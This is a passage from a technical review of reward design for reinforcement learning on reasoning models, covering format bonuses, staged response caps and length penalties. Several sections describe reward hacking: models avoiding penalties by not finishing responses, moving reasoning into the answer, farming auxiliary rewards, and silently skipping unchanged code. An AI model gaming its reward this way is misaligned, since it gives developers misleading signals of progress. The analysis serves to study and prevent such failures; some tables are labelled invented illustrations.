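Partial credit usually needs more care than a format bonus because it can stay informative for much longer. Qian and colleagues tested stricter versions of their correctness reward from the first training step. The strictest, which gave credit only when the entire set of tool calls matched the reference, lowered BFCL accuracy from 46.20% to 36.72% on the 1.5B Qwen model, from 52.98% to 51.40% on the 3B one, and from 44.10% to 35.95% on Llama. They did not test switching to exact matching later in training, when more rollouts would earn full credit.

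*DocPO* makes that kind of change smoothly. It trains a model to convert images of documents into text, formulas and tables, and scores each output from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference. The growing exponent mentioned earlier follows this formula:

$$R = M^{\gamma(s)}, \qquad \gamma(s) = 1 + 8\left(1-e^{-s/\tau}\right),$$

where $M$ is the original score, $s$ is the training step and $\tau$ sets the pace. The exponent starts at 1, reaches about 6 after $\tau$ steps and approaches 9. A controller shortens $\tau$ when recent rewards are more spread out.

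Unlike a simple change of weight, the exponent survives GRPO's normalisation whenever a group contains at least three different scores:

| Original score | Advantage with exponent 1 | Advantage with exponent 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| 0.60 | −1.70 | −1.49 |

With the higher exponent, an output that scores 0.90 is no longer reinforced in this group. The gap between the two best outputs also grows, so training more strongly rewards correcting small remaining errors.

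The experiments on tables include several constant exponents, which makes them more informative about timing than most of the comparisons above:

| Exponent | Table score |
|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 91.70 |
| Constant at 2 | 92.1 |
| Constant at 4 | 91.9 |
| Constant at 8 | 92.3 |
| Growing, without the controller | 92.73 |
| Growing, with the controller | 93.01 |

The schedule's exponent has an upper limit of 9, so the arm with a constant exponent of 8 is nearly a constant arm at the schedule's final setting. The schedule finished 0.4 to 0.7 points ahead, which favours starting with lenient partial credit. However, scores for the constant exponents vary by a few tenths without a clear trend, and without repeated seeds, some of the advantage could be noise.

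Sharpening can't fix partial credit that rewards the wrong thing. Under ToolRL's formula, calling the wrong tool with two correct parameter names and values earns 3 points out of 4, the same as calling the right tool with one wrong value. MATCH avoids this by giving no credit for parameters unless the tool name is right. It also keeps a small, constant format term.

With the same 7B model and training data, this reward scored 59.62% on BFCL, compared with 57.73% for ToolRL's reward. When both runs also used MATCH's method for selecting training problems, the scores were 62.87% and 60.05%. Neither reward changed on a schedule. Developers should therefore check what partial credit a model can earn without making progress on the task before deciding how quickly to remove it.

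### A procedure for removing a format bonus

The first step is to find out whether the verifier depends on the format. The developer can take a few hundred correct answers, break the format in the ways the model tends to break it, and score them again. If they score zero, the correctness reward already enforces the format. If they keep their reward, as they can in tool calling, something else has to enforce the format after the bonus is removed. Each formatting rule needs its own check, because a verifier may require the answer box but not the tags around the reasoning.

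The next step is to measure compliance on held-out prompts at the sampling temperature used in training. A reasonable threshold is 99% on three checks in a row. With one response to each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error at 99% is about 0.3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 99% from 97%. Responses that hit the length cap should be counted separately, since they may lack an answer box only because they were cut off.

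Once compliance passes the threshold, the bonus can fall linearly over about 50 steps, for example from 0.5 to 0.05 when the correctness reward is 1. The exact shape of the decline probably matters less under GRPO than under GDPO, because GDPO magnifies small differences in a nearly saturated reward.

From that point, it is sensible either to keep the 0.05 bonus until training ends or to replace it with a hard check that gives the correctness reward only to responses in the right format. A hard check prevents the model from earning reward for well-formatted wrong answers, but it also gives no signal about format in groups where every answer is wrong. It is a poor choice at the start of training, when it would withhold reward for right answers from a model that has not yet learned the format. Removing the bonus completely is safest when the verifier already depends on the format.

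The remaining risk is format drift, where compliance falls after the bonus is reduced. ToolRL doesn't fully test for this, since none of its schedules reduces the format reward to zero. Xin and colleagues' correctness-only run reached 95.0% compliance without a bonus, only 1.3 points below the format-only run, which is reassuring for boxed answers.

To detect drift, the developer can continue the compliance checks after the decay and score each response twice. The strict score requires the right format, while the lenient score accepts a right answer wherever it appears. These figures are invented:

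| Step | Format bonus | Compliance | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 99.2% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| 150 | 0.05 | 99.0% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| 250 | 0.05 | 99.1% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| 350 | 0 | 96.1% | 61.2% | 63.5% |

Between steps 250 and 350, strict accuracy falls while lenient accuracy rises, so the model is solving more problems but losing 2.3 points to bad formatting. Restoring the 0.05 bonus should fix this without going back to an earlier checkpoint.

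A parallel run that keeps the original bonus shows whether the decay helped. If the two runs have the same compliance and lenient accuracy several hundred steps later, the saturated bonus was probably harmless, and later runs can keep it constant.

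## Raising the response cap in stages

Many recipes start reinforcement learning with a low response cap, often about 8,000 tokens, and raise it during training. By contrast, the budgets described earlier shrink, and Liu and colleagues used a fixed 4,000-token cap in DLER. Starting with a low cap is mainly meant to save compute, because long rollouts take a lot of it to generate. But correct answers that exceed the cap earn no reward, so the model could learn to stop attempting problems that need long answers.

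### How a low cap changes cost and reward

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for a hard problem. Without a response cap, four would finish with the right answer, after 5,000, 9,000, 11,000 and 14,000 tokens, and four with a wrong answer, after 4,000, 6,000, 7,000 and 12,000. All eight finish under a 16K cap, and GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer an advantage of −1.

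Under an 8K cap, four of the rollouts stop before reaching an answer. If they score zero, only the 5,000-token answer earns any reward. It gets an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven rollouts get −0.38. Three of those seven would have been right if they had finished, so the update discourages a correct 9,000-token solution as much as a wrong answer. When the cap rises to 16K, the same solution gets an advantage of 1.

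The low cap saves 14,000 of the group's 68,000 tokens. It can save proportionally more time, because a batch often has to wait for its longest response, which is now 8,000 tokens instead of 14,000. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained open mathematics models in the *MiroMind-M1* project and found that generating rollouts was the main bottleneck in training. A few very long responses could hold up a whole batch and leave processors idle.

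He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, split the average reward under a cap into two factors:

$$\text{average reward} = p \times q,$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts that finish and $q$ is the accuracy of those that do. In the example, $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.25, which gives 0.125. The model can therefore earn more by solving problems better or just by finishing more often.

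In their own run, about 40% of responses hit the 8K cap at first. Training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps mainly because that share fell sharply. Accuracy among finished responses, $q$, dropped over the same period and began to recover only afterward. A rising reward early in a low-cap stage is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. The drop in $q$ isn't clear evidence of worse reasoning either, because the model was starting to finish responses to harder problems, which it was more likely to get wrong.

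### What to do with rollouts that hit the cap

Developers can give cut-off rollouts zero reward or use a graded penalty that starts before the cap, as in Apriel-Reasoner and *MindGPT-4ov* (2025). They can also exclude cut-off rollouts from the update, either keeping them in the group's mean and standard deviation or removing them from those as well.

The table gives the advantages for the same eight rollouts under an 8K cap. In this example, the graded penalty grows linearly from 0 at 6,000 tokens to 1 at 8,000, and truncated rollouts receive the full penalty.

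| Rollout | Zero reward | Graded penalty | Excluded from update only | Excluded from update and group statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 5,000 tokens | 2.65 | 2.11 | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| Wrong, 4,000 and 6,000 | −0.38 | 0.64 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 7,000 | −0.38 | −0.09 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Cut off, would be right (three) | −0.38 | −0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut off, would be wrong (one) | −0.38 | −0.83 | 0 | 0 |

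The graded penalty makes the update reinforce two wrong answers, because so many other rollouts score even lower. Excluding rollouts that run past the cap stops the update from discouraging long right answers, but makes exceeding the cap safer than giving a wrong answer.

Zero reward can also penalize long rollouts more than the table suggests. Many recent recipes, including Skywork-OR1, weight every token in a batch equally. The four cut-off rollouts contain 32,000 tokens and the three finished wrong answers contain 17,000, so under that weighting the cut-off rollouts account for about two-thirds of the negative weight.

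He and colleagues compared zero reward with both forms of exclusion, using a 7-billion-parameter distilled model and an 8K cap. When they also removed cut-off rollouts from the group statistics, accuracy among finished responses kept rising, but more responses hit the cap and overall training accuracy fell. They describe this as a form of reward hacking, and the advantages above show the incentive behind it. With 32K tokens at test time, all three treatments reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024. They adopted zero reward because it made responses much shorter.

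*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which trained another 7B model in stages, gives a different result for 8K. About 30% of responses initially exceeded that cap, and excluding them from the update worked clearly better than giving them zero reward. The advantage was smaller at 16K and nearly gone at 24K, and at 32K zero reward did better. Both runs in each comparison started from the same checkpoint, so differences carried over from earlier stages don't explain the pattern.

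The difference at 32K was modest in mathematics (71.4% against 70.2% on AIME 2024) and larger in programming (48.0% against 45.1% on LiveCodeBench v6). The model trained with zero reward stayed ahead when both models had 64K tokens. This result counts against a claim in *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a model card for a related project, that excluding cut-off rollouts is what lets a model trained at 32K make use of 64K.

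*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also reports that excluding cut-off responses helped substantially at 8K but little at 20K. At 20K, the cut-off responses were mostly unproductive, so excluding them removed a useful signal against rambling. The best way to treat cut-off responses therefore depends on how many would have been correct if allowed to finish. It is unclear why exclusion gave no lasting benefit at 8K in the Skywork-OR1 test, though the two studies used different starting models and trained for different lengths of time.

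*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for 8B and 14B models, changes how it treats unfinished responses as it raises the cap. Its 8B models first train at 24K, where 30–50% of responses initially fail to finish. The update skips these responses, out of concern that scoring them zero would penalise long reasoning on difficult problems and sharply reduce accuracy. At 32K, only 5–10% of responses fail to finish at the start of the stage, and unfinished responses score zero.

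### DeepScaleR and the comparisons that followed

DeepScaleR is the usual template for staged caps and one of the mathematics pipelines to which Yuan and colleagues added Short-RL. Luo, Tan and colleagues built it by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 problems with only a correctness reward. They capped responses at 8K tokens until step 1,040, 16K until step 1,520 and 24K after that.

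Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached about 33%, 38% and 43% in the three stages. The model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, puts the starting score at 22.9%, but the same starting model scored 28.8% in the final evaluation. If the lower figure was measured under the 8K cap, more than half of the first stage's ten-point gain may have come from fitting answers into the limit. (The card also lists 43% at the end of the 16K stage, probably a misprint for 38%, since its next line starts the 24K stage at 38%.)

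Training DeepScaleR took 3,800 GPU hours. Luo and colleagues estimated that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training on a model of this size, with about 8,000 steps at 32K or more, would take at least 70,000. DeepScaleR's shorter run of about 1,750 steps accounts for a factor of 4.6 in this 18-fold difference. Luo and colleagues did not train a second model at 24K throughout, so their result shows that a staged cap can work, but not that it works better than a fixed one.

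He and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B twice, once with a 16K response cap from the start and once with an 8K cap that rose to 16K at step 540. All other settings were the same. Both runs levelled off at about 60% on AIME 2024. The staged run caught up within roughly 500 steps of the change and saved about 100 training hours over 1,000 steps.

In another of their runs, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B scored about the same on AIME 2024 after the 8K stage as the model it started from, with 32K tokens available to both, but its mean response had fallen from about 12.5K tokens to 5.4K. Accuracy and length then rose together in the later stages, and the finished model scored 69.8%. The 8K stage had removed a lot of unneeded text without preventing the model from learning to write longer solutions later.

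This result favours the final-weight hypothesis, if we treat the cap as part of the reward. Two runs with different early caps and the same final cap ended at about the same accuracy. However, the comparison stopped at 16K tokens, only a little above the starting model's average length on AIME, so a loss of accuracy on problems that need 30K tokens could have gone unnoticed.

In the MiroMind-M1 experiments, Li and colleagues extended the comparison to 32K by training a 7B model under a 16K cap for 1,200 steps and then raising the cap to 32K. Responses settled at 8,000–9,000 tokens in the first stage and grew past 13,000 in the second. A run capped at 32K throughout reached competitive accuracy but trained more slowly. Li and colleagues suggest that the staged model may do better when output is limited, though they base this partly on their 32B model, which was trained under caps of 16K, 32K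 and 48K and had no single-stage run to compare against.

Anyone repeating the 7B run would have to decide how to handle cut-off responses. In the general description of the method, they receive zero reward, but according to the account of the 7B training, the first stage discarded them. As the table of advantages shows, this choice can change whether the update discourages a long correct answer.

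*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* gives stronger evidence for starting with a low cap. Its model reached 56.7% on AIME 2025 after training at 8K and then 16K, while a run that went straight to 16K levelled off at 51.8%. The 8K stage had initially lowered the score, from 48.4% before reinforcement learning to 44.6%. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned from a much larger one, whose solutions were too long and complex for it to reproduce well, and that the 8K stage taught it a more compact style.

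A lasting benefit like this is evidence that training history matters, although the exploration hypothesis predicts the opposite effect. During the 8K stage, the model also trained for at least 1,200 extra steps on relatively easy problems. Repeating those steps on the same problems with a 16K cap would show how much of the 4.9-point advantage came from the cap.

Training longer at 8K did not increase the benefit:

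| Steps at 8K | AIME 2025 after the 8K stage | AIME 2025 after the 16K stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| 1,600 | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| 2,300 | 46.8% | 54.8% |

The developer therefore doesn't need to wait for accuracy to recover fully before raising the cap. In the earlier *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) run, the average response grew from about 4,000 tokens to 6,500 and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps of raising the cap to 16K.

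### Caps that are too low or too high

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *FASTCURL*, tried to improve on DeepScaleR with the same starting model and data. In DeepScaleR's logs, about 42% of outputs hit the cap at the start of the 8K stage. Some of these outputs were for problems that need long solutions, and others were for problems with many conditions, which the model checked repeatedly. Short prompts tended to lead to shorter responses, so Song and colleagues used problems with short prompts in the 8K stage.

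After stages at 8K, 16K and 24K, the model averaged 55.0% over five mathematics benchmarks. They then tried different caps for a fourth stage, chose the best result, and tried different caps again for a fifth:

| Added stage | Cap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 32K | 56.6% |
| Fourth | 24K | 56.5% |
| Fourth | 16K | 57.5% |
| Fifth, after 16K | 24K | 55.6% |
| Fifth, after 16K | 16K | 56.7% |
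| Fifth, after 16K | 8K | 53.5% |

A cap of 16K did best both times, so their best schedule raised the cap to 24K and then lowered it back to 16K. At the end of the 24K stage, the average response was only 6,000–7,000 tokens. Song and colleagues argue that the higher cap encouraged repetition, which the lower cap removed. With only single runs, the one-point advantage in the fourth stage could be noise, but the drop at 8K is less likely to be.

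They also measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy quickly fell to a low value with caps of 4K, 8K and 12K, but stabilised with caps of 16K, 20K and 24K. Low entropy makes the rollouts in a group more alike, so the update has fewer different approaches to compare. The exploration hypothesis proposes a similar mechanism, with a length penalty instead of a low cap.

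However, the 8K stage in Skywork-OR1 did not prevent later gains. Skywork-OR1 used a controller that strengthened an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below a target. It also sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1, higher than FastCuRL's 0.6, which makes them more varied. An 8K cap may therefore be safe only if something else keeps the rollouts varied. Testing this would require running both caps with and without the entropy controller.

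Other settings had a larger effect than the cap. With the same five caps (8K, 16K, 24K, 16K and 16K), removing the entropy bonus and the penalty for drifting from the original model raised FastCuRL's average from 56.7% to 61.6%. Some of this gain may have come from longer training. The best cap of 16K was therefore found for only one 1.5B model and one set of training settings, and copying it to a model whose right answers are much longer would be risky.

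### When starting low does lasting damage

*GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, provides the clearest evidence against staged caps. It compares training with a 64K cap from the start to training with caps that rose to 64K. The staged run lost accuracy early on, did not recover it in the final 64K stage, and finished behind the single-stage run. The comparison used a smaller experimental model, so it doesn't measure the effect on GLM-4.5 itself.

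They argue that the model had already learned to write responses of up to 64K tokens during supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated written solutions, and that lower caps made it "unlearn" this ability. Its average response became shorter, and raising the cap later did not restore the lost performance. The exploration hypothesis predicts this result. The final-weight hypothesis can't easily explain the gap, because both runs had the same final cap. However, the published evidence is one pair of accuracy curves, and a longer final stage might have narrowed the gap.

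The comparisons with a fixed cap differ mainly in what the model could already do:

| Source | Starting model's responses | Caps in the staged run | Staged run compared with a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | About 12.5K tokens on AIME 2024 | 8K, then 16K | Same accuracy, about 100 fewer training hours |
| Li and colleagues | 8K–9K after adapting to the first cap | 16K, then 32K | Similar accuracy, faster training |
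| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Just over 5K on training problems | 8K, then 16K | 4.9 points higher on AIME 2025 |
| *GLM-4.5* | Trained on responses up to 64K | Rising to 64K | Lower accuracy |

A small distilled model often writes far more than it needs, so a low cap can remove repetition and leave useful reasoning mostly intact. More of the experimental GLM model's long reasoning may have been useful, so a low cap could have removed more of value. Average length alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because responses averaging 12,000 tokens might be sound solutions throughout, or 6,000-token solutions followed by needless checking.

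Nemotron-Cascade supports this distinction. Its 8B models were trained with response caps of 24K, 32K and then 40K. The 14B model, which was already more accurate, started at 28K to avoid an initial drop in accuracy, then went directly to 40K. During the 8B models' 40K stage, accuracy on the hardest AIME problems rose from 30% to 40%, but no run continued at 32K for comparison.

At the other extreme, a model that starts with short responses has little long reasoning to lose under a low cap. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) started with a model that had not been fine-tuned on long reasoning, trained it with an 8K-token cap for 300 steps, and then raised the cap to 12K. *AgentMath* (2025), whose starting model often wrote more than 32K tokens on complex problems, started with a 48K cap and raised it to 72K and then 96K.

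Where the table shows equal accuracy, the staged run has the advantage because it usually generates less text over the same number of steps. It could use the saved compute to train for longer and might then reach higher accuracy. The GLM result is different because the staged run ended with lower accuracy, and saving compute on each step is of little use if later training cannot make up the loss.

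### Longer inputs are a separate schedule

Some recipes also use stages to raise the limit on the input, which is the documents or code that the model reads before it responds. A larger input limit gives the model more material to search, but a correct answer earns the same reward as before. The schedule therefore makes the task harder without changing how long the model can reason.

For software repair, Nemotron-Cascade raised the input limit from 16K to 24K tokens once the reward levelled off, and kept the output cap at 16K. The longer inputs could hold more of the project's files. Training at 24K from the start converged to a worse result, which the team attributes to the model's difficulty in combining information across long inputs. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) also lengthens inputs in stages for long documents, from 32K to 64K to 128K tokens, and caps output at 2,048 tokens throughout.

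Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, set the maximum document length in stage $m$ to

$$L_m = \min(L_{\max},\ L_0 \times 2^m),$$

with $m$ starting at 0. Their experiments used two stages, at 16K and 32K. They credit this curriculum with a substantial part of their gains, but a model that has finished the second stage has also trained for longer. A run at 32K for the same total number of steps would show whether the order of the document lengths mattered.

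Stages aren't always necessary for long inputs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a single stage with inputs of up to 32K tokens and a total limit of 49K. Training stopped after about 30 steps because the model's outputs then began to lengthen rapidly. Developers who extend the input should therefore watch output length too.

### Choosing the first cap and when to raise it

The first cap should depend on the length of the starting model's correct responses. The developer can measure this by sampling responses to a few hundred training problems under the intended final cap. A cautious choice is the lowest cap that fits 80% of the correct responses to problems the model solves less than half the time. Averages over all problems understate the length these harder problems need, because easy problems supply most of the correct responses and need fewer tokens.

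Several published runs succeeded with 30–50% of responses hitting the first cap, so the 80% rule will sometimes be stricter than necessary. It still seems a sensible default, since the GLM result suggests that the damage from a low first cap can be permanent, while the benefit is mostly saved compute. If the rule gives a cap close to the final one, the developer should train at the final cap from the start.

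The developer also needs to know whether cut-off rollouts would have reached the correct answer with more room. Every 100 steps or so, a script can continue a few hundred of them up to the final cap. If many turn out correct, excluding cut-off rollouts from the update is safer than giving them zero reward. If hardly any do, zero reward is better because it discourages rambling. A developer who excludes them should also monitor the share of rollouts that hit the cap, since the model can avoid penalties for wrong answers by not finishing.

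That share is not enough to decide when to raise the cap. Nemotron-Cascade's stages lasted until it came down to about 10%, and rStar2-Agent changed caps when it had steadied near 10% and both reward and test scores had levelled off. AgentMath's rule instead raises the cap when the share goes above 10%. These rules suit different situations. A model that is learning to write more concisely needs time to adapt to the cap, while one whose useful solutions are getting longer needs more room. Accuracy at the final cap helps to tell these apart, as in this invented run with a first cap of 8K and a final cap of 32K:

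| Step | Responses that hit 8K | Of those, right when continued | Right answers lost, as a share of all rollouts | Held-out accuracy at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 14.0% | 56.0% |
| 100 | 20% | 30% | 6.0% | 54.0% |
| 200 | 12% | 30% | 3.6% | 55.5% |
| 300 | 10% | 31% | 3.1% | 55.8% |
| 400 | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 55.7% |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it. At step 100, accuracy is down two points, but the model is still adapting quickly. By step 400 all the measures have levelled off, and 3% of all rollouts are right answers that the cap prevents from earning reward. This is a good time to move to 16K, even though accuracy is slightly below its starting level. If accuracy at 32K had kept falling through step 200, returning to the starting checkpoint and using a higher first cap would be safer than relying on a later stage to recover the lost accuracy.

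After each increase in the cap, response length and accuracy should both rise within a few hundred steps. If responses get longer but not more accurate, the developer should return to the previous cap, since 16K beat 24K and 32K in FastCuRL's fourth stage. The last stage should use the length the finished model will have available and run until accuracy levels off.

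## Testing whether a schedule has only delayed reward farming

A schedule can appear to protect accuracy only because training stopped before accuracy fell. Responses can keep shrinking for hundreds of steps after a length penalty reaches full strength, and accuracy may not drop until late in that period.

### Good and bad reasons for shorter responses

Useful compression removes repetition and needless checking while the model solves as many problems as before. In a length collapse, accuracy falls with length. If the penalty counts only the reasoning section, the model can also avoid it by writing its working in the final answer. Another possibility is a shortcut that works on problems like those in training but fails elsewhere. Comparing several measurements helps to tell these outcomes apart:

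| Outcome | Reasoning length | Answer length | Accuracy on problems like the training set | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful compression | Falls | Little change | Holds | Holds |
| Length collapse | Falls sharply | Varies | Falls | Falls |
| Text moved into the answer | Falls | Rises | Often holds | Often holds |
| Shortcut | Falls | Varies | Holds | Falls on some tasks |

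Total reward is also worth recording. If it rises while accuracy falls, the model is farming the auxiliary reward. If both fall, training has made the policy worse even by the reward it is meant to maximize.

### Two routes to collapse

The collapsed runs described earlier come from Lee and colleagues, who tested 11 reward settings to find out why length penalties cause collapse. They count a run as collapsed when its average reasoning length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on MATH500, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps.

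One of the two routes they describe begins with a length penalty on wrong answers. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty slightly favours short wrong answers over long ones, and the effect builds up over many updates. In groups with only wrong answers, GRPO cancels the penalty's weight, so the pressure towards short answers is much stronger. A group of 16 rollouts has a 2.8% chance of being all wrong on a problem the model solves 20% of the time, and a 44% chance on one it solves 5% of the time.

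The other route needs only a brevity bonus for correct answers. When every answer in a group is correct, the weight of that bonus cancels in the same way.

The evidence for the first route is weaker than their summary suggests. They report that all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the other six. But one of the collapsed methods, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length, according to their list of formulas. Three more used the formula that, as printed, favours longer wrong answers. The clearest example is a plain penalty on every response. Training with it ended at 68.0% accuracy on MATH500, with an average of only 561 tokens.

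The evidence for the second route comes from the two correct-only runs described earlier, which differed only in random seed. The table adds an estimated reward for each checkpoint, calculated as accuracy times $1 + 0.3(1 - \text{length}/8192)$. The estimate omits the format reward and is approximate because the published lengths include the final answer.

| Step | Seed A | Estimated reward | Seed B | Estimated reward |
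|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 tokens | 0.96 | 87.8%, 4,753 tokens | 0.99 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 1.00 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 1.05 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 1.02 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 1.04 | 67.8%, 970 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 1.06 | 55.8%, 984 | 0.71 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 1.03 | 59.6%, 591 | 0.76 |

Seed B's reward rose without a loss of accuracy until step 400, and then both fell, so farming can't explain the fall. Seed A's estimated reward also fell after step 1,000, at about the length where seed B began to fail, although Lee and colleagues call seed A stable. This fits the earlier suggestion that seed A was collapsing too, about 600 steps behind seed B. The last drop in accuracy is only 17 problems out of 500, so a few hundred more steps would have been very informative.

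Results on harder problems make seed A look worse:

| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 55.3%, 9,579 tokens | 30.0% |
| Seed A, step 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 33.2%, 4,767 | 10.0% |
| Penalty on every response, step 400 | 86.8%, 3,279 | 54.2%, 7,150 | 30.0% |
| Penalty on every response, step 1,200 | 68.0%, 561 | 32.5%, 1,222 | 0.0% |
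| ACOER, step 1,200 | 88.4%, 2,134 | 55.3%, 5,177 | 36.7% |

On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, seed A lost 22 points and finished level with a collapsed run. Its loss on MATH500 was much smaller. But good scores on harder benchmarks can also hide a problem. The run with a penalty on every response still did well on them at step 400, when it had shortened its MATH500 answers by 41%, and the problem showed up only with further training.

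Lee and colleagues propose ACOER, shown in the last row. It gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers and measures their length against a moving budget of 85% of the recent average length of correct answers. After a 200-step warmup, the bonus weight rises by 2% per step from 0.02, up to a maximum of 0.5. The weight falls by 5% whenever accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over the last 100 steps.

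If accuracy never dropped that far, the weight would pass seed A's constant 0.3 after about 137 steps of growth. ACOER may therefore have kept its accuracy without a lower final weight, which would be encouraging for scheduling. However, its moving budget and the shape of its bonus also differ from seed A's, and the ACOER result comes from one run. The bonus formula as printed takes the logarithm of a negative number for answers more than 2% longer than the recent average, so anyone reusing it needs to limit the length ratio first.

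The experiments also suggest that the share of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward could give early warning of collapse. This share stayed below 35% in stable runs, but in runs that later collapsed it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. Logging it adds almost no overhead, although the thresholds may not carry over to other rewards or group sizes.

### Accuracy losses in short runs

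A strong penalty can visibly reduce accuracy much sooner. In *Step-GRPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a constant length penalty based on the one in *Kimi k1.5*. Accuracy on their validation set fell from about 0.82 to 0.74 as responses became shorter.

Step-GRPO counts reasoning steps instead of tokens, treating words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" as the start of a new step. A correct answer earns less reward if it takes more steps than the average correct answer in its group. Training also cuts some rollouts short once the model is confident of an answer, which gives the model examples of stopping early. Validation accuracy stayed near 0.82 while responses shrank from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000.

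The difference is smaller on the benchmarks. Across six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 79.9% before training, 78.4% with the constant penalty and 82.1% with Step-GRPO. On AIME 2025, the model scored 60.0% both before training and with the penalty, although the paper says the penalty lowered its accuracy. Step-GRPO also shortened responses less, to 68% of their original length compared with 53% for the penalty, so the gap in accuracy may partly reflect length.

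Results on GPQA, one of these benchmarks, show why held-out tests need a comparison run with no length penalty. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on its science questions fell from 62.1% to 55.6% after training with the penalty, and to 54.6% after training on the standard GRPO reward without it. Training on mathematics probably caused most of the loss, but without the second run the loss could have been attributed to the penalty.

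All of this happened within 100 training steps. In *PACE* (2026), accuracy under a constant length reward collapsed only after about 150 steps, and the collapses that Lee and colleagues reported took several hundred. Step counts are not directly comparable because batch sizes and learning rates differ, but a run that is stable for 100 steps may still fail later.

### Text that moves into the answer

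Lee and colleagues applied their length term only to reasoning tokens, so a model could reduce its penalty by moving its working into the final answer. This may have happened in one run that they count as collapsed, which ended with an average of 1,453 tokens per response. If its reasoning averaged under 500 tokens, as their example threshold would require, an average of more than 950 tokens per response were outside the reasoning section. Measuring the two sections separately would confirm whether the working had moved.

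The answer can also grow longer when there is no length penalty. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a mixture of mathematics, science and general requests, such as writing tasks. The general requests had no single right answer, so another language model scored the responses from −5 to 5. Without a length penalty, answers to these requests grew rapidly while the thinking section stayed about the same length, probably because such scoring models tend to give longer answers higher scores.

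They responded with two penalties. One applies when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the thinking section and peaks at a difference of 2,048 tokens. The other applies to answers over 1,024 tokens and stops growing at about 4,096. With both in place, thinking and answers grew together, and answers stayed shorter than in the run without penalties. The comparison covers only length, so it doesn't show how much the penalties improved answer quality.

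The same penalties failed when Zeng and colleagues trained on general requests alone. The thinking and answer sections both began to grow abnormally after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at around step 150. The formulas allow this growth. A model can avoid the first penalty by lengthening its thinking along with its answer, and the second penalty stops increasing once an answer passes 4,096 tokens. With a weight of 2, the answer penalty can deduct at most about 2 points, which a higher score could offset.

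### Shortcuts that mathematics benchmarks miss

In a 2026 experiment on the side effects of length penalties, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems and then tested it on very different tasks. Wrong answers earned 0, and right answers earned GRPO-λ's reward for penalised groups, with an adjustable strength $\alpha$ in place of 0.2. The researchers did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so changing $\alpha$ directly affected the update.

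Accuracy on AIME 2025 held steady during training, but each checkpoint's score came from only one response to each of the 30 problems. At 65% accuracy, that gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a 10-point loss could easily go undetected.

A spelling test did reveal a change. The models had to count the errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelled word. Over 100 attempts, the original model was right 94% of the time, and the model trained for 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$ was right 84% of the time. The original model checked the text word by word. In half of its wrong attempts, the penalised model considered whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. It went back to checking word by word when asked to work step by step, so it had changed its usual strategy without losing the ability.

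The 10-point difference is about 2.3 standard errors, and every attempt used the same text. The baseline was the model before any reinforcement learning, so the length penalty may not account for the whole change.

The researchers found a milder shortcut in programming. The model had to move one function out of a class and return all the code. With 50 attempts per task, the most compressed model often stopped before copying out the rest of the class. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed editing, its performance recovered fully. The model had been skipping text that needed no changes, and its reasoning showed no sign of a decision to do so.

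More reassuringly, one measure of faithfulness rose as the penalty became stronger. The researchers gave the model 5,000 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, they checked whether its reasoning gave the hint as a reason. About 59% of the increase in faithfulness in the most heavily penalised model remained after they accounted for its shorter responses. However, earlier work that counted any mention of the hint had found a decline, so the result depends on how faithfulness is defined.

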